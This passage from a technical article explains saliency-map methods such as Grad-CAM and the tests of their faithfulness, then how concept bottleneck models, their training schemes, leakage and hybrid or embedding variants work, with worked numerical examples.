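and ReLU turns this into [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.0]]. The top-right cell held the strongest evidence against the class, but on the finished map it looks the same as a cell with no evidence either way. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the ReLU because maps without it sometimes spread beyond the object in question and located it less accurately.

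### Smooth edges from a coarse grid

A Grad-CAM map of the cuckoo has 64 numbers, and the photograph has 89,401 pixels. Software enlarges the map to the photograph's size by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of the nearest cells. In the two-by-two example, the point where all four cells meet gets (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 1.0)/4 = 0.375, a number the network never computed. The smooth contours around a highlighted beak come from the same blending.

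Each of the 64 cells covers a square about 37 pixels wide, which could easily contain the beak, the eye and some of the background. A finer grid helps only a little. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used a 14-by-14 grid with cells 16 pixels wide and found that the maps showed the relevant region of the hand but could not separate the fingers. Late layers also have wide receptive fields, so a bright cell over the beak doesn't prove that the evidence came from there.

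Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but their maps are noisier and less specific to the class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called RefineCAM, which multiplies an early layer's map by the maps of all the deeper layers, so that a pixel stays bright only if every layer highlights it. Multiplication cannot recover a region that one of the maps has missed.

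### Randomising the network

If a network identifies cuckoos by their leafy twigs, a correct map should highlight the twigs rather than the bird. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, calls an explanation faithful if it marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a map can match the object's outline without being faithful, and that a faithful map can miss the object.

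Adebayo and colleagues proposed that, at a minimum, a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet with random numbers, block by block, from the output to the input, and compared the new maps with the originals after each of the 17 steps. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps from the fully random network as from the trained one, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens Grad-CAM maps by multiplying them by guided backpropagation maps.

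A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing about how a digit's shape relates to its name, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The guided backpropagation maps still highlighted most of the digit, and someone who saw only those maps could easily mistake them for sensible explanations.

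Even an untrained network can produce a plausible map. Consider a network with a single three-by-three kernel, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a photo of a bird, this pattern is the same across a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at the edge of a wing, so the map traces the wing's outline even if the kernel is random. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps of the failing methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

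Results for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of the bird, a junco, remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, because the formula multiplies by the pixel values, which had not changed. But the signs of the map's values were scrambled almost at once, and with signs included the correlation with the original map fell to zero. Grad-CAM passed, except that according to SSIM, a measure that compares local patterns of brightness, its maps for Inception-v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

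### Objections to the randomisation checks

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the images in these randomisation tests were too simple. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map that correctly highlights the digit for a trained network may well highlight it for a random one too. Similar maps before and after randomisation are therefore weak evidence about the method.

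They therefore built images that each contained two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. To do this well, the network must use the espresso and ignore the baboon. In their examples, gradient maps and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for untrained ones. Guided backpropagation therefore passes the check on this task. The comparison is visual and covers few images, and the network's accuracy was only about 77%, but it shows that guided backpropagation is not always independent of the model.

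Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more technical objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that when two maps are compared by SSIM, pure noise gets close to the best possible score, because noise never resembles the map it replaces. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise rather than sensitivity to the model.

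Binder and colleagues also question how much a map should change when a network's later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of smooth water, random layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the water dark both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, randomising one late layer left the logits strongly correlated with the originals, so the explanation should stay similar too. When the researchers covered image regions in order of importance and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation check.

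*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) offers two improved versions of the test, one that averages out noise and one that avoids the biased similarity measures. A method whose maps never change when the weights change cannot explain what the weights do, and the original experiments found examples of such methods. But passing either new version does not show that a method's maps are correct, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

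### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A user might want to know whether the cuckoo score would rise or fall if a certain pixel became brighter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of feature attribution methods cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it gives the features add up to the difference between the score and the average score on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value the method would give it for its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others.

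In a one-pixel example, let the baseline brightness be 0 and the actual brightness 1. Model A has the score *f*(*x*) = *x*. Model B's score rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1.2 at *x* = 0.8 and then falls with a slope of −1, so it also reaches 1 at *x* = 1. By completeness, the pixel's attribution is *f*(1) − *f*(0) = 1 in both models. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises model A's score and lowers model B's. This difference is visible in the plain gradients at *x* = 1, which are 1 and −1, but not in the attribution.

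The general theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with a piecewise linear function further away, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Then, for any two behaviours that a user wants to distinguish and any decision rule based on the attribution alone,

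specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of ruling it out when it is absent. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a specificity of at most 0.1, which is no better than answering "yes" at random 90% of the time.

These are worst-case guarantees over all models in the class, so attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with CNNs trained on three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). They changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether the output rose and how much it varied. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the results little better than chance. So did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the image, although the theorem does not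 apply to these three methods.

The theorem also does not cover Grad-CAM, whose values are not complete. The experiments concern single pixels, while most people use a heatmap to find regions. The results are a good reason not to read a positive value as "more of this would raise the score", but they don't show that a bright patch over the beak is meaningless.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are correlated, no method can rank every pair of features, be faithful to each model and give stable results across equally accurate models. One model can rely more on the first of two correlated features while another relies more on the second, so a faithful ranking must differ between them. This matters for images because neighbouring pixels are nearly always correlated. Someone who retrains a network and gets a different map may have found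 a real difference between the networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about specific changes by making the change and running the model again. This works reliably but can take a lot of computation. For a ten-pixel watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that are sensitive to it, with no false alarms. This estimate relies on an assumption about how fast the model's output can change.

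### Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by building a network that cannot use part of the image. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-16 variant on ImageNet with the connections from the lower nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps fixed at zero. Because the receptive fields of the remaining rows extend downwards, only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no influence at all. The correct class was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of images.

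They then gave it images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the dead zone. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives highlighted large areas of the dead zone. Averaging the gradients causes this. In the two-by-two example, suppose the gradients for the first feature map are [[2, 0], [0, 0]], which average 0.5, and those for the second are −0.2 everywhere. In the first map, only the top-left cell affects the score. But Grad-CAM applies the weight 0.5 to the whole map, so the bottom-right cell gets the highest value, 1.0, although it contributes nothing to the score.

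HiResCAM avoids the mistake by multiplying each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps. For the same numbers it gives [[2, −0.6], [−0.2, 0]], or [[2, 0], [0, 0]] after ReLU. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes the randomisation checks, so passing them does not make a method faithful. Grad-CAM fails in this way only when the layers after the feature maps treat positions differently. If a network goes from its last feature maps straight to pooling and a linear layer, the gradient is the same in every cell of a map, and averaging it loses no information. Standard ResNets and Inception-v3 have this structure, so Grad-CAM on their last layer does not have this fault.

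Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each defined by its combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Removing the beak from an image and running the network again shows how much the output depends on the beak, which can be compared with how strongly a map highlights it. Blacking out part of an ordinary photograph creates an image unlike any in training, and the black patch itself may affect the output. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by including birds with missing parts in the training set. They used the dataset to assess 24 combinations of network and explanation method.

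Even with artificial images, the correct saliency map can be defined in two ways. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes features related to the label from features that influence the model's prediction. Suppose one pixel contains signal plus haze and another contains haze alone. A good model subtracts the second from the first, so its gradient is (1, −1). The second pixel carries no information about the class, but the model can't remove the haze without it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses images in which only a small geometric shape determines the class, and it treats highlighted suppressors as false positives, although they would be correct by the definition of faithfulness used for breast MRI.

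### Which methods hold up now

On ordinary photographs, most evaluations measure how the prediction changes when parts of the image are removed. A deletion test blurs or removes pixels in order of decreasing importance and plots the predicted probability. A small area under this curve means the probability fell quickly, as it should if the map is faithful. An insertion test restores the pixels in the same order, and a large area indicates a faithful map. According to the breast MRI study, the results depend on the size of the patches and on what replaces them. The study also cites a benchmark that retrained networks after removing the highlighted pixels, in which several methods did little better than a random ranking.

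Average drop, a popular score for saliency maps, measures how much a network's confidence falls when only the highlighted regions remain visible, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, and it scored about as well as real explanations. To test the scores, they trained networks to identify coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds unrelated to the class. Average drop had the weakest correlation with whether a map covered the shape.

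Their own score, ARCC, had the strongest. It combines a deletion test, a check of whether the map stays similar when the network is shown only the highlighted regions, and a preference for small maps. They applied it to ten methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the average score for five of the methods; higher is better.

| | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
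| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| DeepLift | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the gradients differently, and Score-CAM replaces gradients with the network's scores for masked copies of the image. DeepLift compares activations with those for a baseline image. No method was best on all four networks. DeepLift was the best of the ten on VGG11 but one of the worst on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Scores varied widely between images. The activation-map methods ran on an early layer, where they are known to be noisy, so the table provides little evidence about Grad-CAM as people normally use it. RefineCAM improved most of these methods on the three CNNs.

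Preferring small maps also has a drawback, because some networks rely on large regions. The sign-language study compared Grad-CAM, whose maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings, with Grad-CAM++, whose maps fitted tightly around the fingers. Grad-CAM was more faithful on every measure. When only the region highlighted by Grad-CAM++ remained visible, the network's confidence fell by 97.40% on average, so it must have been using something outside that region.

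*AgroVisNet* (2026) tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on photographs of diseased leaves by removing the pixels each method ranked highest. The areas under the deletion curve were 0.356 and 0.340, worse than the 0.225 for random removal. The paper attributes this to disease texture covering the whole leaf, so that plenty of evidence remains after one compact region is removed. Random removal may be an unfair comparison because it damages the texture everywhere at once, but a single bright region was still a poor summary of what this network used.

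*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs an image from the activations that support a class and uses the image's brightness as the map. On the CUB bird photographs, using a ConvNeXt network, this method beat the best of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM by about 13 points on insertion and 25 on deletion. Score-CAM still matched the outline of the whole bird best, which is a different goal.

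Evaluation scores also have to suit the method being tested. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations measure faithfulness by completeness, which integrated gradients satisfy by construction. For a CNN that ends in pooling and a linear layer, the best-supported choice is CAM or Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer, because the map divides the logit exactly among image locations, apart from the negative values that Grad-CAM drops. If dense layers follow the convolutions, HiResCAM is safer. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues that finding out what a model relies on requires changing the image, so a heatmap is best used to choose which regions to cover up first.

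### Finding evidence that nobody thought to label

Used in this way, saliency maps can reveal that a network relies on a feature missing from a list of concepts. Domeniconi and colleagues describe an imaginary collection of x-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on it would learn to detect the cross. A faithful map would highlight the cross, and covering it up would confirm the problem. The ten findings in the knee CBM include nothing about marks left by a scanner or technician, so none of its concept scores would be labelled as such a mark. To find the fault with a saliency map, the user has to notice a highlight in the wrong place, but needs no concept annotations or new training.

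The espresso and baboon images are direct evidence that gradient maps can show which of two objects a network relies on, and determining whether it relies on a bird or the background is much the same problem. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps closely resembled those made by covering each part of the image in turn. Grad-CAM can take far less computation, because the covering method requires a separate run of the network for every patch. They list detecting biased datasets among Grad-CAM's main uses.

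The user still has to recognise the fault. Domeniconi and colleagues warn that people who expected to see the tumour may dismiss the map with the highlighted cross as a bad explanation. User studies show how often people benefit from heatmaps in practice. Maps are also most useful when the unwanted evidence is in a separate place. If a scanner makes the whole image slightly brighter, for example, there is no particular spot to highlight.

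### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

Even a perfectly faithful map doesn't show what the network found at the highlighted place. CAM loses this information because *M*(*i*, *j*) is a weighted sum of all the feature maps at that position. Suppose one feature map responds to curved outlines and another to dark colours, both with a weight of 1. At the beak's position, a curved pale beak might give activations of 2 and 0, and a straight dark beak might give 0 and 2. The map has the value 2 in both cases.

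Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat but does not make clear why the network chose this particular kind of cat. They multiplied the map by guided backpropagation to bring out the stripes and pointed ears. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, failed the randomisation checks, and a viewer would still have to guess whether the network used the stripes, their colour or the texture of the fur.

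One can list the largest terms *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) at the beak instead of summing them all. This shows which feature maps contributed, but in a standard CNN the maps are identified only by number, and naming them runs into the same problems with polysemantic units and unreliable labels.

For the knee x-rays, location is often the least informative part of an explanation. Bone spurs, hardened bone and a narrowed joint space can all occur on the inner side of the same knee, within a few cells of a coarse heatmap, so a bright area there could reflect any of the three. A radiologist who disagrees with the predicted grade can see which side of the joint the network relied on, but not which finding to dispute.

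## How does a concept bottleneck model work?

A CBM computes the grade as *f*(*g*(*x*)). The concept encoder *g* produces one score per finding, and the label predictor *f* combines the scores into the grade. The radiologist can therefore dispute a particular finding.

### A prediction worked by hand

Take a model with three concepts and two species, A and B, whose label predictor computes

evidence for A over B = 2 × (curved beak) + 1 × (red wing) − 2 × (white throat).

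A positive total means A and a negative total means B. For one photograph, the encoder outputs scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution with the beak corrected to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved beak | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Red wing | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| White throat | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Total | | | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The model predicts B. If a birder sees that the beak is curved and changes the value for that concept from 0.2 to 1, the total rises to 1.5 and the prediction becomes A. This only requires recomputing the sum, without retraining the model or running the encoder again.

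These contributions also explain the prediction. The white throat was the only evidence for B, and it narrowly outweighed the red wing and the beak. Any beak score above 0.25 would have given A. The contributions add up exactly to the total, as the cells of a class activation map do, but each contribution here comes from a named concept.

The signs of the contributions depend on what a score of zero means. Here it means "certainly absent", so a beak score of 0.2 contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, slightly in favour of A, even though the encoder has in effect classified the beak as straight. Compared with an average bird whose beak score is 0.5, the same score contributes 2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.6. Both numbers are correct because they use different baselines.

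With 200 species, each has its own list of weights, and the evidence for A over B is the difference between their logits. The weights 2, 1 and −2 would then be differences between two lists. One list means little by itself, because adding 5 to every species' weight for "curved beak" would raise all 200 logits by the same amount and leave the probabilities unchanged. It therefore makes more sense to ask why the model chose a cuckoo over another particular species than simply why it chose a cuckoo.

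### Which part a person can read

A person can read only the step from concepts to label, and only if *f* is small and linear (or about as simple). *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) divides models of this kind into a backbone that computes a hidden representation, a map from that representation to concepts, and a map from concepts to the label. The backbone contains nearly all the weights and remains an ordinary deep network. In the example, the table shows why the model chose B but not why the throat scored 0.7. Explaining that score requires using saliency maps or probes on the encoder, with all the problems they have on a standard model.

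The number of concepts matters because a person has to take in the whole list. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes a skin lesion classifier with only eight concepts, whose weights are easy to check against medical knowledge. Blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks count towards "malignant", while regular streaks and typical pigment networks count towards "benign". The training also penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to zero. The bird model has 112 contributions for every pair of species, so in practice a person would look at only the largest few.

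A linear *f* is readable, but it cannot express some simple rules. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of a label that applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a constant *b*, this would require *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* to be positive, and *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* to be negative. Each pair adds up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no such weights exist.

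For the knees, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network as *f*. The contribution of a bone spur then depends on the other nine scores, so it has no fixed weight, but a radiologist can still change the spur score and see how the grade changes. Definitions differ on whether a model with a nonlinear *f* counts as a CBM. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) includes a linear label predictor in its definition.

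Debot and Marra distinguish functional interpretability, where *f* is a simple function, from representation interpretability, where *f* uses only inputs with a human meaning. The knee model has only representation interpretability, while a model with a linear *f* and one unnamed input that encodes the answer has only functional interpretability. Both classifications rely on the assumption that the concept scores represent the concepts they are named after.

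### Two losses and three training schemes

For a yes-or-no concept, the usual concept loss is

concept loss = −*c* log *p* − (1 − *c*) log(1 − *p*),

where *c* is 1 if the annotation marks the concept as present and 0 if it marks it as absent, and *p* is the predicted probability. If the annotation says that the cuckoo's beak is curved, a prediction of 0.88 costs 0.13 and a prediction of 0.12 costs 2.12. The label loss is the same as in a standard model. For the knees, where findings and grades are numbers on a scale, both losses are squared errors.

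Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the losses. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts from images, and the label predictor *f* learns separately from the annotations. The two parts are connected only when the model is used, so *f* receives scores such as 0.2 and 0.7 after being trained only on zeros and ones.

Sequential training avoids this mismatch by training the encoder first and then training *f* on the encoder's predictions. If the encoder often misses curved beaks, *f* can learn to give that score less weight. The drawback is that when a person corrects a score, the corrected value looks like an annotation, and only an independently trained *f* has learned from annotations.

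Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

As λ goes to zero, the concept losses disappear, leaving the loss of a standard model. As λ grows without limit, the concept losses alone determine the encoder and the label loss affects only *f*, which amounts to sequential training. Koh and colleagues tried several values of λ and, among the models that still predicted the concepts well, chose the one with the highest task accuracy. This gave λ = 1 for the knee dataset and λ = 0.01 for the bird dataset.

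Because the concept loss is summed over 112 concepts, a value of 0.01 gives them a combined weight of 1.12, but the loss on any single concept does little to counteract the label loss. Suppose *f* uses logits with the weights from the example, and the photograph shows an unusual bird of species A with a white throat. The model gives A a probability of 0.8 and "white throat" a probability of 0.9. If the throat logit rises by a small amount ε, the label loss changes by (0.8 − 1) × (−2) × ε = 0.4ε, and the concept loss by (0.9 − 1) × ε = −0.1ε.

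The label loss therefore pushes the throat score down, because a white throat counts against A, while the concept loss pushes it up towards the correct value. With λ = 1, the label loss pushes four times as hard as the concept loss, and the score falls until the two balance. With λ = 0.01, it pushes 400 times as hard. Koh and colleagues describe this as letting the model refine its concepts to improve the prediction. It can also add information about the species to a concept score, which is a form of leakage. In independent and sequential training, the label loss does not affect the encoder.

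### Yes-or-no scores, probabilities and logits

The encoder can pass its concept scores to *f* in several forms. One is a hard score, which is either 0 or 1. The simplest way to get one is to round the probability, which turns the example's scores into 0, 1 and 1 and the total into −1. Rounding discards the encoder's confidence, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the uncertainty in a different way. Their hard model trains *f* on the annotations and averages its prediction over the possible combinations of concepts, each weighted by its probability. Three concepts have eight combinations. If the model converts a total *s* into a probability with 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), the average probability of species A is 0.47, while putting the concept probabilities directly into the formula gives 0.48.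 With 112 concepts there are too many combinations to list, so the model averages over a random sample.

Sampling each concept separately can produce combinations that no animal has. If the encoder gives "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each, a quarter of the samples will have both. Havasi and colleagues fix this by predicting the concepts in order, with each prediction based on the image and the concepts already sampled.

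Soft scores are the probabilities themselves, and they can carry information besides confidence. Havasi and colleagues imagine a model that distinguishes cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. The encoder might give cats 0.91 for fur and 0.89 for tail, and dogs the reverse. All four scores are accurate enough to keep the concept loss low, but a label predictor with weights of 100 and −100 turns the difference of 0.02 into 2 units of evidence for "cat". Rounding the scores to 1 would remove this signal. However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a large enough set of hard scores can still carry more information than one might expect.

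Logits pass on the most information, because they have no upper or lower limit. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9. Koh and colleagues connected *f* to the logits in their sequential and joint bird models. When they used probabilities instead, the joint model's error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squashing the logits into the range 0 to 1 made training harder. This is plausible, because the slope of the sigmoid is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so very little of the label loss's gradient reaches the encoder.

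The contributions also change, because a logit of zero means a probability of 0.5 rather than certain absence. With the same weights, the beak's probability of 0.2 becomes a logit of −1.39 and contributes −2.8 instead of 0.4. Corrections become less natural too, because no finite logit represents certainty. To correct a logit, Koh and colleagues therefore set it to the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits if the concept was present, and to the 5th if it was absent.

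### Adding inputs without names

This design assumes that the named concepts are enough to determine the label. If two species have the same beak, wings and throat, no label predictor can distinguish them using only the three scores in the example. This problem is called concept incompleteness, and the common remedy is to widen the bottleneck so that other information reaches *f*.

A hybrid model adds unnamed units next to the named ones. Annotations train the named units, and only the label loss trains the others. Suppose the bird model gets one unnamed unit with a weight of 3, and the unit's value for the photograph is 0.6. The unit contributes 1.8, which raises the total from −0.1 to 1.7 and changes the prediction to A. The contributions still add up exactly to the total, but the largest one now comes from the unnamed unit.

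Debot and Marra studied a model that predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph is young. Many of the ten largest weights in its linear label predictor belonged to unnamed units. To measure how much models depend on these units, known as a side channel, they replaced the units' values with ones that do not depend on the image and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. In models trained only for accuracy, the prediction often changed, in some cases even when the named concepts were sufficient for the task. A model may therefore use unnamed units simply because they are available.

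They then added a penalty for predictions that change when the side channel is removed. In the celebrity model, the large weights moved to concepts such as "gray hair", which made the list much more readable, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. This result comes from one attribute in one dataset. A linear model for a rule like "exactly one of two" would lose far more accuracy, because it needs the unnamed units to supply the combinations of concepts that *f* cannot compute.

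Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that unnamed information need not spoil the named concepts. The paper tests a hybrid bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. Training added a second label loss, computed after replacing every concept score with its annotated value, so the model can do well only if *f* makes good use of correct concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts with the largest weights to those in an independently trained model that had only the 22 concepts. On average, 4.31 of the five matched. Two training runs of the independent model matched on 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss matched the independent model on only 2.01.

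This is good evidence that the hybrid ranks the named concepts sensibly, but it does not show that those concepts determine the prediction, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the independent model, so many of its answers must depend on information missing from the independent model's scores. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial. The reply to critics is that a strict bottleneck with the same 22 concepts would explain no more and be wrong more often.

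Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether unnamed units capture the information missing from the named concepts, which could keep the named units free of it. They used three independent concepts, one of which had no labels. The extra unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes contained information about the other two.

### Fitting only what the concepts miss

A residual model adds a second prediction to the one based on concepts. In the version by Yuksekgonul and colleagues,

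logits = *f*(concept scores) + *r*(backbone representation),

where *r* is another linear layer. The order of training is important. They train *f* on the concept scores first, freeze it, and only then train *r* to correct the remaining errors. This prevents *r* from taking over work that the concepts can do, whereas in a hybrid model trained jointly the named and unnamed units compete from the start.

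The weights in *f* stay the same with or without the residual, and a user can drop *r* to see what the concepts alone predict. With the residual, however, those weights no longer determine the final answer on their own. If the concept contributions add up to −0.1 and the residual to 0.4, for example, the concept-based explanation favours B but the model predicts A. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their residual mostly changed the prediction when the concept-based one was wrong, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Although the residual is linear, it is also hard to interpret because its inputs are the unnamed numbers in the backbone's representation.

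Havasi and colleagues built a side channel from a few unnamed yes-or-no concepts, which carry much less information than a full representation. A small extra network can estimate the likely values of the unnamed concepts from the named ones, giving a prediction that depends only on the named concepts. Users can therefore choose between the more accurate prediction and the fully explained one. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out the main difficulty with side channels, which is that correcting the beak score does not change any information about the beak that the side channel also carries.

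### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened the bottleneck without adding a separate path. Their model represents each concept by a vector, called an embedding, instead of a single number. For every image and every concept, it computes one vector for "present", *v*⁺, and one for "absent", *v*⁻. A small layer reads both and outputs the probability *p* that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

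*v* = *p* × *v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) × *v*⁻.

Suppose that for "curved beak" the "present" vector is (1, 2), the "absent" vector is (−1, 0.5) and *p* is 0.1. The mixture is (0.1 − 0.9, 0.2 + 0.45) = (−0.8, 0.65). If a birder sees a curved beak and sets *p* to 1, the label predictor *f* receives (1, 2) instead. The correction replaces the whole vector, so *f* gets everything the model computed for the case where the beak is curved.

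To prepare the model for corrections, training replaces each *p* with its annotated value a quarter of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that these models responded well to corrections, while hybrid models with the same number of units barely responded. In one of their bird experiments, each vector had 16 numbers, so *f* took 448 inputs for 28 concepts.

The drawback is that a concept's name no longer fixes the meaning of the input. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* that the individual numbers in a concept's vector have no meaning of their own. If *f* is linear, one can still add up the contribution of a whole vector. If the weights for the beak vector are (1, 0.5), the corrected beak contributes 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. But the model computes new vectors for every photograph. For another bird, the "present"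 vector might be (0.2, 0.4), and a beak that is just as certainly curved would then contribute only 0.4. Two birds with identical concept scores can therefore get different predictions in a concept embedding model, whereas an ordinary CBM with the same *f* always gives them the same one.

The difference between the two vectors can contain information about the species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of vectors for "white wings" tended to come from birds of the same species. They take this as a sign that the vectors capture meaning beyond the yes-or-no label. It also means that an input labelled "white wings" gives *f* a lot of information about the bird's species.

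Barbiero and colleagues tried to make the last step readable again by using the vectors only to generate a rule. For each concept, small networks use the vector to determine whether the concept matters for the class and whether it should be present or absent. The rule for a banana might be "yellow and not round", with "soft" left out as irrelevant. The model then applies the rule to the ordinary concept scores. A person can check every step from the rule to the label, but the choice of rule is harder to check because opaque networks generate it and it can differ from one image to the next. Debot and Marra therefore classify the rule as a side channel.

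### Corrections that reach the unnamed units

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a correction to a named concept also updates the unnamed units. For each image, the encoder predicts an average value for every logit, named or unnamed, and a table of covariances that describes which logits tend to be high or low together. These define a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. The model draws logit values from this distribution, converts them to zeros and ones, and passes them to a linear label predictor.

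When someone corrects a concept, the standard formula for a Gaussian gives the new average of each unnamed logit. With one concept and one unnamed unit,

new average = old average + (covariance ÷ variance of the concept) × (change in the concept's logit).

Suppose the beak logit has an average of −1.4 and a variance of 1, an unnamed unit has an average of 0, and their covariance is 0.5. Correcting the beak logit to 2 raises it by 3.4, so the unnamed unit's average rises by 0.5 × 3.4 = 1.7, and the corresponding probability rises from 0.5 to 0.85. If the unnamed unit had partly duplicated the beak score, it would no longer conflict with the correction.

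Marcou and colleagues also train with the label loss on corrected concepts. With the covariances alone, a version with 500 unnamed units hardly responded to corrections. They note that the covariances may be too small to have much effect, because the encoder can also make two logits rise and fall together across images by changing their averages.

This design still leaves some units unnamed, and it makes the effect of a correction harder to calculate. In the first example, correcting the beak from 0.2 to 1 added exactly 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. With this design, the same correction also changes other concepts and unnamed units, each with its own weight, so a reader can't work out its effect from the beak's weight alone.

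The same layout also appears in language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer between its backbone and its output layer. The model combines a library of over 33,000 named concepts with unnamed concepts and a residual. The logit for each possible next word splits exactly into contributions from these three sources. In larger models, more of the prediction went through the concepts and less through the residual, although some of those concepts are unnamed.

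## Where do the concepts come from when no one has labelled them?

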